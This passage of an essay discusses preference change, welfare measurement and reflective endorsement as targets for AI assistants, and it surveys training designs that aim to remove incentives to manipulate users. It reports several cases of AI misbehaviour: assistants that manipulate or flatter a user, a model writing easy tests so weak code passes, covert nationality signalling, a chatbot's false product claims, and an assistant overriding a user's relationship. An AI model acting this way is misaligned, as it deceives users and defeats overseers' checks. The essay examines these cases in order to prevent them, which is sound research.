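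The economist Amartya Sen used the idea to argue against measuring well-being by happiness or satisfied desires. People who are hungry, ill and without shelter can still score well on such measures, he observes, if they have learned to "take pleasure in small mercies" (quoted in LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*). Sen proposes looking instead at what people are able to do and be. Nussbaum (2001), in *Adaptive preferences and women's options*, argues that anyone who defends universal norms has to distinguish among the things people actually desire. For example, if a girl never expected to go to school and doesn't ask to, her silence does not show that schooling would be worthless to her.

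Adjusting to one's options is often sensible. A runner who injures a knee and comes to love swimming has an adaptive preference, but it isn't one that needs correcting. In *In defense of adaptive preferences*, Bruckner argues that many preferences other philosophers dismissed as sour grapes are fully rational and worth pursuing. He distinguishes them from the bad ones by whether the person would endorse them on reflection, which brings his view close to theories based on what an ideally informed version of the person would want. If Bruckner is right, the fact that a preference arose from limited options does not by itself discredit it.

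Outsiders may also see adaptive preferences where there are none. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* discusses the philosopher Serene Khader's warnings to people who want to intervene in the lives of the deprived. One mistake is to assume that a choice shows what someone would want all things considered, when they may only be making the best of a bad situation. A woman who stays with a domineering husband because she cannot support her children alone may have no illusions about him. She needs an income, and trying to correct her values would be useless and insulting. Outsiders can also mistake an unfamiliar way of living well for a failure to live well.

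Khader's warning complicates Sen's and Nussbaum's argument but does not refute it. Satisfaction can hide deprivation, as they say, but an outsider who sees that someone is deprived still does not know whether her values have adapted to it. To find out, one could ask what she would choose if she had better options or, where possible, provide those options and see what she chooses.

### When someone else causes the change

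Most of these theories describe people choosing for themselves. Ruth may gamble on becoming someone who loves parenthood, partly because it is her life and she will live with the result. A company, therapist or government that changes her values cannot appeal to that reason, and her later approval is not enough to justify the change.

In later work, Pettigrew discusses this problem for nudges, which steer people's choices without forbidding any option. One test of a nudge is whether people judge it legitimate after it has worked. L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein objected in 2019 that this test often gives the wrong answer when the nudge leads to an experience that changes people's values. People may approve of the nudge only because it gave them the values they now use to judge it. Pettigrew accepts the objection and uses his averaging method to look for a better test.

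Averaging alone does not solve the problem if the influencer is powerful enough. Suppose the influencer could make Ruth so devoted to parenthood that she would rate it at 40 instead of 12. Parenthood would then win the average across her two selves unless her present self had at least five sixths of the weight. Giving less weight to selves with very different values would help, but somebody would have to decide how much less, and it should not be the influencer.

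Later approval is still some evidence. If most people changed by a programme come to regret it, that is a strong reason to doubt the programme. Approval is harder to interpret, because both a good change and a successful manipulation would produce it. It is more convincing if the person wanted the change beforehand, understood what was happening and could have stopped. Alice had asked for the opposite, so her later contentment does little to justify what her assistant did.

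## Can welfare be measured when the measuring preferences change?

A policy or a popular product can change the preferences of millions of people. Economists usually judge policies by preference satisfaction, which means that a policy makes someone better off if it moves them to a situation they prefer. This standard lets people decide for themselves what is good for them, but it becomes unreliable when preferences are endogenous, or partly formed by the economic system being evaluated. In *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences*, von Weizsäcker (2013) compares this to measuring a table with a rod whose length depends on the table.

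Suppose Alice spends 10 hours a month on short videos and 40 on books, and a new app would change this to 40 hours of video and 15 of books. She prefers the first mix while she is used to reading, and the second once she is used to video. An economist who judges each change by the preferences people have before it will oppose both the switch to video and the switch back, while one who uses the preferences they have afterwards will favour both. Advising everyone to stay where they are would only favour whichever situation came first.

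### Holding tastes fixed

Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, avoid the problem by assuming that underlying tastes "neither change capriciously nor differ importantly between people". They explain changes in behaviour by changes in prices, incomes and skills. In their model, people use goods, time and skill to produce what they ultimately want, such as the enjoyment of music. Listening builds up skill, so an hour of music gives a practised listener more enjoyment than it gives a beginner. As her skill grows, she needs less time to get the same enjoyment, so she consumes more of it, although her underlying taste for it has not changed.

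Heroin works the other way. Each episode of euphoria makes later euphoria harder to produce. If users cut back on euphoria only a little as this happens, they take more heroin and get less euphoria from it.

Stigler and Becker treat advertising similarly. Suppose a bracelet costs $10 and a buyer thinks it gives her one unit of prestige. If advertising convinces her that it gives two, the price of prestige falls from $10 to $5 a unit. She may buy more bracelets even though her desire for prestige is unchanged.

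With tastes fixed, an economist can in principle rank any two situations, including Alice's two months. But nobody observes prestige or a stock of musical skill directly, and an economist can nearly always suppose some hidden stock that would explain a change in behaviour. Stigler and Becker accept that their thesis cannot be proved directly and want economists to judge it by how much it explains. That is a reasonable test for a theory of what people buy, but a weak basis for judging their welfare. If the extra prestige exists only in the buyer's mind, she pays for something she doesn't get, yet her purchases look the same as if the prestige were real. The approach also cannot help when someone's values really do change, as in a religious conversion, because it assumes that this does not happen.

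### Steps that people approve at the time

Von Weizsäcker accepts that preferences change, but assumes that people who prefer another situation to their current one will still prefer it once they are used to it. He calls such preferences adaptive, but his condition is broader than Elster's sour grapes and includes fixed preferences as a special case. His other name for this condition, preference conservatism, is less confusing.

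He then considers improving sequences, in which a person prefers each new situation to the previous one, judging by the preferences they formed while living with the previous one. The numbers below fit his simple two-good model. Alice would refuse to go straight from the first row to the last, but she will approve every step if she has time to get used to each mix.

| Hours of video | Hours of books | Video × books |
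| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 40 | 400 |
| 13 | 33 | 429 |
| 18 | 26 | 468 |
| 25 | 20.5 | 512.5 |
| 32 | 17.5 | 560 |
| 40 | 15 | 600 |

In this model, every step Alice approves raises the product in the last column, so no series of approved steps can take her back to the start. A month with 30 hours of video and 12 of books has a product of 360. As with the month of 40 and 15, Alice would refuse this month at first but prefer it to her original one after getting used to it. However, no series of approved steps leads from her original month to this one, while one does lead from this month to the original. The method can therefore rank changes that look identical if one asks Alice only before and after.

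More generally, von Weizsäcker looks for an index *V* that doesn't depend on a person's current preferences, where *V*(*y*) is greater than *V*(*x*) exactly when an improving sequence leads from *x* to *y*. He proves that such an index exists if improving sequences never lead back to where they started and if what a person eventually chooses on a given budget doesn't depend on their initial tastes. If the eventual choice does depend on initial tastes, people can get stuck in a situation that is better than similar alternatives but worse than a less similar one.

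Preference conservatism alone does not rule out circles. Suppose someone used to A ranks B first, then A, then C. Someone used to B ranks C first, then B, then A, and someone used to C ranks A first, then C, then B. Each move, from A to B, B to C and C to A, looks like an improvement both before and after the person makes it, yet the three moves together return them to where they began. To exclude such cases, von Weizsäcker also assumes that preferences vary smoothly, that more of a good is always better, and that indifference curves from different preferences cross in a regular way.

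It is easiest to see why this helps if we assume that satisfaction has a common scale and that people who are used to a situation get the most satisfaction from it. Moving to a preferred situation then raises satisfaction, and getting used to it can only raise satisfaction further, so a person who keeps moving to situations they prefer can never return to where they started. His main theorem does not require the common scale.

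Some people may like change for its own sake. *The Welfare Economics of Adaptive Preferences* (von Weizsäcker, 2005) calls these preferences "anti-adaptive" because a situation becomes more attractive once the person has left it. A recommender could lead such users back to where they started, with their approval at every step, and we could not tell from the index whether they had gained anything.

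The theory also needs a reason to think that an improving sequence is good for the person. Von Weizsäcker assumes that people would rather follow one than stay where they are, even knowing their preferences will change. Vanberg, in *Adaptive Preferences, Normative Individualism, and Individual Liberty*, finds this plausible for learning the piano but much less so for alcohol and tobacco, where people also come to like what they are used to. Vanberg also warns that the index could justify coercion. If the end of the sequence is better, a government might force people straight to it, as a parent might force a child to practise the piano.

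Gradual change is also worrying, because a recommender could raise Alice's video hours in small steps until she reached a month she would have refused at the start, and this would register as progress on the index. Von Weizsäcker even considers it a strength of markets that entrepreneurs can introduce products most people would have rejected beforehand but approve of afterwards. However, his 2013 model lets only a person's own past consumption change their preferences, so it does not cover an assistant that wins Alice's approval for each step by flattering or misleading her.

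### People who choose their outlook

*A Theory of Chosen Preferences* (Bernheim, Braghieri et al., 2021) models people as adopting worldviews, which shape how they judge their experiences. When they consider a new worldview, they evaluate the future partly by their current one, with weight *λ*, and partly by the new one. The paper says a person with a low *λ* has mindset flexibility.

Suppose a lawyer who cares about status rates her job at 6 and teaching at 3. If she came to care more about service, she would rate teaching at 9. Becoming a teacher with this new outlook is then worth

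3*λ* + 9(1 − *λ*) = 9 − 6*λ*.

She will make the change if *λ* is below one half. Pettigrew recommends a similar sum for Ruth's decision about parenthood, but here *λ* describes how much weight a person gives her current outlook, not how much it deserves.

In the online appendix, Bernheim and colleagues prove that a person can become entrenched. If no other worldview rates the person's favoured action as highly as their own does, they will never leave their worldview once *λ* is high enough. The appendix also covers naive people, who expect each new worldview to be permanent. They may change worldview several times, but they don't cycle. Whenever they switch actions, the new action scores higher than the old one when each is rated by the worldview most favourable to it, so with a finite number of actions they eventually stop.

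When there are two worldviews, people who can see ahead may move gradually from one to the other. If one makes them happier whatever they do, they move toward it by mixing the two. They can keep acting as before for several steps and change their actions only at the end.

The model can therefore rank outlooks from the standpoint of a person with a given *λ*, if ratings under different worldviews are on the same scale. The ranking may predict whether the lawyer will change careers, but it does not show that the change is good for her. The model also provides no way to judge a new outlook that someone else picks, though AI researchers have used it to simulate how people respond to recommenders.

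### Ranking only where choices agree

In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) try to judge welfare without deciding what people really want. They describe each choice by the available options and the conditions under which the person chooses, such as the order of the options, the default or the time. Option *x* is unambiguously better than *y* if the person never chooses *y* when *x* is available, whatever the conditions.

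This ranking cannot be circular. Suppose *a* beat *b*, *b* beat *c*, and *c* beat *a*. A person offered all three could not choose any of them, because each would be on the menu with an option that beats it. But Bernheim and Rangel assume that people choose something from every finite menu, so the circle is impossible. This holds even if the person's other choices are erratic.

A drawback of Bernheim and Rangel's approach is that it leaves many comparisons unanswered. In an example based loosely on an experiment, a shopper picks strawberry jam over any other single flavour but buys nothing when there are thirty flavours. Bernheim and Rangel accept both strawberry jam and nothing as possible best choices from the large display. The shopper may have truly wanted nothing, or may have found thirty flavours too many to think about, and the choices alone do not show which.

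If being used to video counts as a condition of choice, Alice's two months are not ranked either, because she picks reading under one condition and video under the other. The same is true of her conflicting instructions about fast food. When people choose differently in advance and on the spot, some economists trust the advance choice because temptation is distant, and others trust the later one because people appreciate a reward properly only when it is near. Bernheim and Rangel conclude that choice patterns cannot settle which choice to trust.

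If any condition can occur with any menu, and people choose consistently under each condition, the method amounts to imagining a separate self for each condition and ranking one option above another only when all the selves agree. This rule is close to ParetoUD and has the same weakness when a system is good at changing people.

Bernheim and Rangel suggest that economists can recover some comparisons by excluding choices made in situations that confuse or manipulate people. If the assistant manipulated Alice into her later choice, only her original instruction would count. But this requires a test for manipulation that does not rely on her choices.

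### Opportunity in place of satisfaction

Sugden (2004), in *The Opportunity Criterion*, judges economic systems by the opportunities they give people instead of by preference satisfaction. He argues that opportunity and responsibility have moral value even for people whose preferences are incoherent. He models an economy in which rational traders compete for profit by dealing with consumers who are not rational, and shows that the economy meets his criterion in equilibrium.

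Changing Alice's tastes does not change this measure. If a video app adds a chronological feed and keeps everything else, her opportunities grow whichever feed she comes to like. If the app replaces one feed with another, each menu contains something the other lacks, so we can't rank them just by asking which is larger.

Alice's request that her assistant refuse to order fast food is hard to assess on this view. Granting it removes one of her options tonight, but a rule against granting it would deny her the opportunity to bind herself. An assistant that soothes away her worries about her health is even harder to assess, because it removes none of her options. *Taking psychology seriously* calls Sugden's proposal a step in the right direction but argues that it neglects what psychologists know about agency. That objection seems right for Alice, who could have every option open and still have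 little say in how her wants develop.

Markets may also change the people who use them. Montesquieu thought that commerce made manners gentler, while Marx and Engels thought it left self-interest as the only bond between people. In *Endogenous Preferences*, Bowles (1998) reviewed research from several disciplines and found that economic institutions appear to shape people's tastes, values and psychological dispositions, as well as how they see their choices.

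Carpenter (2005) tested part of this idea experimentally in *Endogenous Social Preferences*. People cared less about others in more anonymous settings. Competition reduced their concern further by encouraging opportunism, and the market institution itself also reduced it. Such an experiment is poor evidence of how decades of buying and selling affect someone's values. But if the effect lasts, a market could give people every opportunity Sugden asks for while making them care less about one another, and a measure of opportunity would not detect that loss.

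## Should the target be what people would endorse on reflection?

While Alice's assistant soothed away her worries, her satisfaction rose and her options stayed the same, so nothing looks wrong by either measure. But she would probably object if she understood what had happened and had time to think about it. This suggests that the assistant's target should be reflective endorsement, which is what a person would approve of after informed, unhurried thought.

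This target is attractive because the assistant would no longer gain by misleading Alice. An informed Alice would know what the assistant had done, so calming the real Alice with half-truths would not improve the informed Alice's verdict. In DR-MDP terms, this is privileged reward with the person's reflective self as the judge. The protection holds only while the verdict is independent of what the assistant does to Alice. If developers estimate the verdict from her ratings, or start the imagined reflection after the assistant has already changed her, the assistant can once again gain by influencing her.

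### Wanting to want something

In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished ordinary desires from second-order desires, which are desires about what to desire. Two addicts may crave a drug equally and take it equally often, but one hates the craving and wants it to lose its power, while the other is glad to have it. A system that learned only from this behaviour would treat them alike. Frankfurt thought the unwilling addict lacked freedom of will because he did not want to be moved by the desire that moved him.

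Second-order desires are one kind of meta-preference, and they can be as ill-founded as any other desire. Someone brought up to be ashamed of eating may wish she had no appetite for harmless food, and an assistant that acted on this wish would harm her.

Other philosophers therefore asked what people would want if they were better informed. Roderick Firth (1952) analysed moral judgments in terms of an ideal observer who knows all the non-moral facts, imagines them vividly and is impartial. Such an observer might tell Alice to give her dinner money to famine relief, but that doesn't tell us what is good for *her*. Richard Brandt (1979) started instead from a person's own desires. He counted a desire as rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which the person repeatedly and vividly brings the relevant facts to mind. Peter Railton (1986) held that a person's good is what a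 fully informed and clear-thinking version of them would want the actual person to want.

Railton's wording makes the informed self an advisor because what that self would want for itself can differ from what you should do. If you want to see a film, you should look up when it starts, but a version of you who knew everything would not want to look it up. Norlin (1995) notes that these accounts require the advisor to understand the person's possible lives imaginatively as well as intellectually. Much of the later criticism concerns whether anyone could do this.

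### Coherent extrapolated volition

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) turns a similar idea into a proposal for what an extremely powerful AI should do. In the paper's example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A respects his decision but not his "volition", Yudkowsky's term for what Fred would want if he knew more, thought faster and were more the person he wished he were.

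Even when Fred has his facts right, he might want something different if he were more the person he wished he were. Suppose he decides to kill Steve out of hatred, although he believes hatred never justifies killing. If a less hateful Fred would be horrified by the plan, then killing Steve is not part of Fred's volition.

The proposal is "coherent" because it covers all of humanity and relies on the wishes that agree after this extrapolation. The strength and clarity of a preference count as well as the number of people who hold it, so a weak and confused preference held by 60% of people might lose to a strong and clear one held by 10%.

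Yudkowsky also describes three ways an extrapolation can be a poor guide. It has *spread* if the person could end up wanting any of several things, and *muddle* if their wishes contradict each other, as when someone would reject a banana if given one and complain if not. *Distance* measures how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. All three should weaken the case for acting more than the case for holding back. If people's remote future selves would probably treasure cheesecake for reasons nobody can now understand, an AI should not fill everyone's life with cheesecake, but it should probably stop people from destroying existing cheesecakes. However, Yudkowsky hesitates to build such rules into the starting procedure because they could make the programmers' mistakes harder to undo.

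### Can one advisor compare many lives?

Sobel's *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) argues that the approach is unworkable. An informed Alice at thirty might give different advice from an informed Alice at sixty, which brings back the problem of weighing a person's selves against one another. Another objection is that people can judge some lives only by living them, and living one can leave them unable to experience another without bias. Connie Rosati (1995) similarly argues that the traits a person needs to appreciate one life may prevent her from appreciating another. For example, a nun and a cheerful cynic could each know every fact about the other's life and still fail to appreciate what makes it worth living.

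To avoid this problem, one might imagine an advisor who lives each possible life in turn, forgets it before starting the next, and recovers all the memories at the end. Sobel replies that remembering a life after living hundreds of others may be very different from living it, and that the process might drive the advisor mad. Even a sane advisor might see the ordinary Alice as we would see ourselves after severe brain damage, and conclude that she would be better off dead.

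*Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* (Muehlhauser and Williamson, 2013) defends the approach by replacing the single advisor with a parliament. An AI would simulate many versions of a person, Alice, that had developed along different paths, and let them vote and bargain. None of them would need to live every life or lose any memories. Muehlhauser and Williamson think this answers every objection except the worry about being better off dead. They admit that the members still could not fairly compare their own lives with all the others, and that somebody has to choose the members. If most possible paths drove Alice mad, most members of a randomly chosen parliament would be mad.

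Their more general defence is that a philosopher's definition of a person's good has to be right in every case, whereas an AI could manage with a reasonably accurate estimate. That is fair, but an estimate can be accurate only if there is a fact to estimate.

In a comment on their essay, Yudkowsky questions whether living a life makes someone judge it correctly. A version of himself addicted to heroin would think heroin was a wonderful idea, but he doesn't consider that a reason to give him any. He also suggests that the advisor who thinks Alice would be better off dead is judging her life as a loss compared with its own, and people typically feel losses about twice as strongly as equal gains. An advisor who judged her life by what it contains might not reach that conclusion.

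The heroin example is convincing, but somebody still has to decide which experiences inform a person and which corrupt them, because parenthood also changes people in ways that lead them to approve of it. Yudkowsky's answer is to judge future experiences by one's present values, including how much one now cares about satisfying desires one might acquire. This protects him from heroin, but it would help Charlie less, because his therapist should help him question his present values.

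Rosati also doubted that such an advisor would have any authority over the actual person. According to Beaulieu's *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Rosati argued that these accounts identify people with their current motivations, although people may hold ideals that conflict with them. Beaulieu replies that we can count a person's ideals among their motivations. An advisor could then take account of Alice's hope of becoming someone who looks after herself, but would still need a way to weigh it against her love of burgers.

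### When reflection could end in different places

Suppose developers simulate Alice's reflection twice, giving her the same facts in a different order. In the first version, she starts by getting to know patients whose illness worsened because they ignored advice. In the second, she starts with patients who followed every rule and came to dread their meals. If early impressions affect how she interprets later ones, she might end up committed to a strict diet in the first version and to enjoying her food at some risk in the second. Both Alices know everything relevant, and neither has made a mistake in reasoning. If what is good for Alice is whatever she would conclude on reflection, no further fact could show which of them is right.

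Asking Alice to choose the procedure doesn't solve the problem, because the actual Alice may have no settled view about how to reflect, or may favour a method that never tests her assumptions. Each reflective Alice would probably favour the method that produced her, and so would a brainwashed Alice. Yudkowsky acknowledges that the process must start from some definition of volition and different starting points may lead to different results, each best by its own standard. He does not mind which result we get, provided it is a nice place to live, but we were supposed to learn what counts as nice through reflection.

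The best reply is to rely on reflection only where different procedures agree. In *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, Yudkowsky gives the example of people who would all object to being turned into paperclips but would disagree about pizza toppings. An AI should then protect them from being turned into paperclips but not intervene over toppings. If people's extrapolated preferences agreed on nothing, he would suspect that the programmers had chosen a silly procedure.

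The two reflective Alices disagree about burgers, but both might reject an assistant that flatters Alice into forgetting her illness, and that would be enough to condemn what the assistant did. So reflection seems more useful for ruling out ways of treating people than for choosing how they should live. Reflection could also make ParetoUD less restrictive, because only selves that had reflected well would have a veto. Someone would still have to define reflecting well, and nobody knows how much real people's reflections would agree.

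### People who disagree with themselves

The target is unclear even before reflection, because a person can want incompatible things at once. *The self-unalignment problem* (Kulveit and Hadshar, 2023) models a person as a set of parts with different goals, a shared picture of the world and some process that turns what the parts want into action. "What the person wants" could then mean the result of that process, what each part wants, or the result of some fairer process.

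An assistant that serves the result of a person's reflection may neglect the preferences that lost out, or even change them. Suppose you ask an assistant to make you more productive. You also care about friends, family, sport and art, and you might well work more if you stopped caring about them. An assistant that made you care less about them would then be doing what you asked.

Serving the parts directly can go wrong too. In another of Kulveit and Hadshar's examples, you ask an assistant to choose a holiday for you and your partner. It simulates years of your inner dialogue, concludes that you are staying with him only because you are afraid of living alone, and books somewhere horrible so that you will break up. Its analysis might be correct, but it has replaced your way of making up your mind with its own.

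Kulveit and Hadshar argue that taking meta-preferences into account just moves the conflict up a level. Alice can want to be disciplined about food and also want to be a relaxed person who doesn't fuss about it. There may be many stable ways to reconcile such wishes, and no basis for choosing among them.

A formal bargain among the parts could have a hidden bias. Kulveit and Hadshar cite a theorem by Andrew Critch about a machine that serves several parties with different beliefs. If its policy is Pareto efficient, the machine will tend over time to prioritise the party whose beliefs best predict what it observes. In a person, such a bargain could favour parts with simple goals, since they can devote more effort to prediction. Alice's wish for tasty food might gain influence at the expense of her vaguer wish to live well, merely because it is a simpler goal.

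An AI may still be able to help someone whose preferences conflict. Yudkowsky considers someone who prefers onions to pineapple on pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. The AI could ask this person to choose from all three at once, or let them pick their own toppings and only make sure the pizza isn't poisonous. These approaches work well for pizza, where a mistake spoils only one dinner, but they are less reassuring when one part of a person wants to end a marriage and another wants to save it.

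### Aiming at norms for the assistant's role

Human helpers rarely know what their clients would want after ideal reflection. A good doctor relies largely on professional standards, such as telling patients the truth and getting their consent. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose something similar for AI. A system with a narrow job should meet standards specific to that job, and a general-purpose assistant should live up to the ideal of a good assistant. The people affected should negotiate and agree on these standards, which they can do without sharing the same values.

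The standards concern how the assistant behaves, so it would not have to decide which Alice is the real one. One plausible standard is that an assistant should remind people of a commitment before helping them break it. Another is that it should never play down a medical risk to cheer someone up. The assistant in Alice's story would break the second standard no matter how contented she became.

Such norms can also allow the influence that tutoring requires, which is a considerable advantage over constrained real-time reward.

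But the standards for different roles conflict. A waiter should bring Alice the burger she orders, a dietitian should ask what happened to her plan, and a friend might do either. A general-purpose assistant plays all these roles, sometimes within one conversation, and no long tradition has established what it owes its users. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recognise that people often contest such standards. To resolve disputes, the people negotiating them would presumably have to ask what users would accept if they understood the consequences, which is again a question about reflective endorsement. But they could answer it publicly for a few general rules, rather than have a machine answer it privately for each user.

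### Limiting how a person may change

Kanwal and Tran offer another alternative, which is to restrict preference change. They call their five restrictions meta-preferences, although designers set them and users haven't expressed them as wishes. One restriction is a test of reflective endorsement, which a manipulator can pass by making sure the person ends up content, but the other four help to varying degrees.

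| Restriction | What it requires | How a manipulator might still pass |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inner coherence | Little conflict among wants, goals, identity and values | Remove one side of the conflict |
| Bounded influence | Preferences stay close to how they would develop under a baseline policy | Stay within the limit, or benefit from a badly chosen baseline |
| Epistemic integrity | No expected increase in factual errors that affect preferences | Change what the person cares about without misinforming them |
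| Empowerment under uncertainty | Keep the person's options open when their preferences are unclear | Make their preferences clear and stable |

Making inner coherence the target may even encourage an AI to manipulate people, because ending Alice's concern for her health early on would produce less total conflict than letting her struggle with it. People usually go through a period of inner conflict as they outgrow a bad habit or a prejudice, so a strict limit on conflict could also prevent them from outgrowing it.

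A rule of epistemic integrity is more useful. An assistant that soothed Alice by making her underestimate her risk would break it. But the rule covers only factual error, so an assistant that left her estimate accurate and taught her not to mind the risk would comply.

Bounded influence offers the most protection, because it doesn't depend on the changed person's opinion. At each step *t*, the system compares the person's expected preferences under its policy with those expected under a baseline policy. Calling the distance between them Δ(*t*), the rule requires

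Δ(*t*) ≤ *δ* at every step, and Σ Δ(*t*) ≤ *B* in total.

Suppose Alice's concern for her health would stay at 8 out of 10 under the baseline, but the assistant lowers it by half a point a month. After ten months the gap is 5 points, and the monthly gaps add up to 27.5. If *δ* is 1, the assistant breaks the rule in the third month, when the gap reaches 1.5. Kanwal and Tran describe *δ* as a limit on the speed of change, but their formula limits how far the person may be from the baseline at any time, so the rule is harder to evade by moving slowly.

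The formula can also miss influence because it compares averages. An assistant might be equally likely to leave Alice obsessed with her health (a concern of 10) or indifferent to it (0). Her expected concern is 5, so if the baseline is also 5, the measured influence is zero. Comparing the full range of outcomes would fix this.

Choosing the baseline is a harder problem. Kanwal and Tran suggest minimal intervention in some settings and a human tutor in education, but they concede that a no-intervention baseline is inadequate for someone already on a harmful path, such as addiction. In that case, a strict limit on departures from the baseline would block recovery along with manipulation, and a loose limit would permit both, because the formula does not distinguish between them.

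Together, the restrictions would rule out manipulation that is large or relies on false beliefs, but they would still allow manipulation that is modest and truthful. Another option is to repair the endorsement test by requiring approval from the person as they were before the influence began, or as they would have been under the baseline. Kanwal and Tran mention testing endorsement over a period instead of only at the end, which would help if the period started early enough. But requiring earlier approval would let Charlie, as he is now, block his own recovery.

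### Who runs the reflection?

No one can give Alice full information or a thousand years to think, so an AI would have to predict what she would conclude if she had them. It would choose which facts and arguments the simulated Alice considers, and in what order. If the order can change her conclusion, the AI has considerable power over the conclusion it is supposed to follow. Kulveit and Hadshar conclude that an AI able to run such a deliberation reliably would already have to be well aligned. Yudkowsky considers extrapolated volition far too difficult a target for a first attempt at advanced AI.

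People could inspect the result before the AI acts on it. Yudkowsky considers appointing a "Last Judge", who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. But a good outcome might look appalling. Many Americans of 1800 would have been horrified by the America of 2000. Even some abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. A judge who vetoes whatever is shocking would block moral progress, while one who trusts the AI's explanation of why the outcome shouldn't be shocking provides little protection.

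For ordinary assistants, Yudkowsky's advice about friends is more practical. He thinks people should not extrapolate a friend's wishes beyond the point where the friend would readily agree, and that if the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, the friend's decision should stand. An assistant following this rule could point out that the diamond is in box B, or remind Alice of what she asked for in the spring, but could not overrule her based on its own prediction of what a wiser Alice would want. Requiring her actual agreement limits what the assistant can do in her name, but that agreement is only as trustworthy as the explanation the assistant gives her.

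## Can the incentive to manipulate be designed out?

Alice would have more reason to trust her assistant's explanations if the assistant gained nothing by changing her. Developers might be able to remove that gain without working out what she would want on reflection. They can change how far into the future the training score extends, which effects of an action count towards it, or what it penalises. Each approach has had some success in experiments, but none removes every incentive for harmful influence.

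### Shortening the horizon

A shorter horizon leaves too little time for some kinds of influence. If talking Alice out of her worries takes twenty conversations, a system trained on ten at a time never completes the plan during training, so training cannot reward it. Other kinds remain possible but stop being worthwhile, because changing someone often lowers reward at first. Converting Bob, for instance, increases total reward only over three steps or more.

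Carroll and colleagues prove a theorem about a person with two possible cognitive states, who can move from the original state to the other but not back, in a deterministic environment. If the system can earn a higher average reward per step after changing the person than it could by leaving them as they are, then over a long enough horizon every policy that maximises real-time reward changes the person.

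This happens because the system loses reward only once, when it makes the change, while the benefit continues. Suppose an assistant earns 6 points a day from a worried Alice and would earn 7 from a carefree one, but would lose 30 points in total by soothing her. It makes up the loss after 30 days, and over any longer period it earns more by changing her. If a carefree Alice were worth only half a point more a day, this would take 60 days, so even a small advantage is enough if the system looks far enough ahead.

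A longer horizon can make a system safer, as Carroll and colleagues' clickbait example shows. Suppose a trusting reader rates clickbait 10 and news 8, but becomes disillusioned after seeing clickbait and then rates everything 3. A system that maximizes only the next rating shows the trusting reader clickbait. Over five steps, starting with clickbait earns 10 + 4 × 3 = 22, while showing only news earns 40, so a system with a longer horizon is rewarded for keeping the reader's trust. Even then, the best policy is to show news four times and clickbait at the last step, for a total of 42, because there are no later ratings to lower. Carroll and colleagues note that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

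Meta's chatbot also exploited an immediate reward when it learned to say goodbye because farewells attracted heart reactions. Han and colleagues suggest that such behaviour may please users now but reduce their long-term engagement. They limited it by giving the reactions less weight. With the heaviest weight, the model sometimes said goodbye over and over. With a moderate weight it did not, though the share of replies containing "bye" still rose to 2.0%.

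### Foresight or hindsight

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) train a system to maximise only the score for its current action. An overseer sets that score before anyone sees the result, based partly on how useful the action seems for the future. The system can therefore learn long plans that make sense to the overseer, but training doesn't reward an action merely for making later high scores easier to get.

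They tested this on Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model that had to write tests for a programming task and then write code that passed them. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but very easy tests, so poor code passed. With MONA, it earned a lower measured score but wrote better code, according to tests it had not written. The easy tests resemble an assistant that makes Alice easier to please before she rates it, although the experiment didn't change anyone's preferences.

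In another experiment, the model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality and then accepted or rejected them using only the rewritten text. The researchers had constructed the data so that nationality perfectly predicted the correct decision. The model learned to hint at nationality through its tone under ordinary training, but not under MONA. For example, the ordinarily trained model described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one.

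MONA cannot prevent misbehaviour that is rewarded within a single step, such as flattery. The model can also gain by misleading the overseer about its current action, and it will not learn good plans whose value the overseer fails to see. Farquhar and colleagues think the method is probably unnecessary for current systems and propose it for much more capable ones.

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) take nearly the opposite approach and ask for ratings only after showing the rater the outcome. They trained a shopping chatbot that could see the details of three products, while a simulated customer had to rely on what the chatbot said. The customer scored 0 for buying nothing, −1 for buying an unsuitable product, and more for buying a suitable product the closer its price was to that of the cheapest suitable one.

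When customers rated the conversation immediately, training the chatbot on their ratings raised their satisfaction but pushed the average value of their decisions below zero. In one example, the chatbot falsely said that two televisions had the 8K resolution a customer wanted. When a language model simulated the outcome of the purchase before the customer gave a rating, both satisfaction and value rose. Both also improved in an online study with human participants. Liang and colleagues explain that a chatbot can distort a customer's expectations of a product but not the simulated outcome, as long as the simulator ignores the chatbot's claims.

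Farquhar and colleagues object to such hindsight because it can bring back plans that exploit later steps. When they based approval in the loan experiment on the decisions of a frozen copy of the model, the model learned to signal nationality to that copy. Hindsight therefore seems better suited to problems like shopping, where the main danger is a false promise and the outcome is easy to check. The customer wanted 8K resolution both before and after the purchase. Hindsight would not help Alice much, because she would look back with the preferences her assistant had given her. Her approval would reward the assistant, as it does under final reward.

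### Ignoring effects that run through the person

Developers can also change which effects of an action count toward the system's score. Suppose a reply can raise Alice's rating either by giving her a better dinner plan or by making her worry less about her diet. A causal influence diagram shows these routes as arrows from the system's action, through the things it affects, to the score. A system has a control incentive over something, such as Alice's worry, if controlling it directly could improve the system's score. This incentive can exist only if the diagram has a chain of arrows from the action through Alice's worry to the score.

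Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose cutting that chain when they calculate the score. Designers first mark some parts of the world as *delicate*, meaning that it is hard to specify what they should be like and that deliberate interference can easily do harm. People's preferences are a good example. The system then scores each action as if the delicate parts had followed their natural course. If *a* is the action, *ā* is a default action and *Z*(*a*) is the state of Alice's preferences after *a*, the scores are:

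- ordinary objective: *U*(*a*, *Z*(*a*))
- path-specific objective: *U*(*a*, *Z*(*ā*))

The reply still earns credit for the dinner plan, but none for its effect on Alice's preferences. To estimate *Z*(*ā*), designers can simulate a default policy they trust, use a rule for how preferences usually develop, or assume Alice's preferences stay as they are now.

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent whose goal is to reach an ice cream before it melts. A person is blocking the short route, a riverside path.

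| Action | If the person is on the path | If the person is in the river |
| --- | --- | --- |
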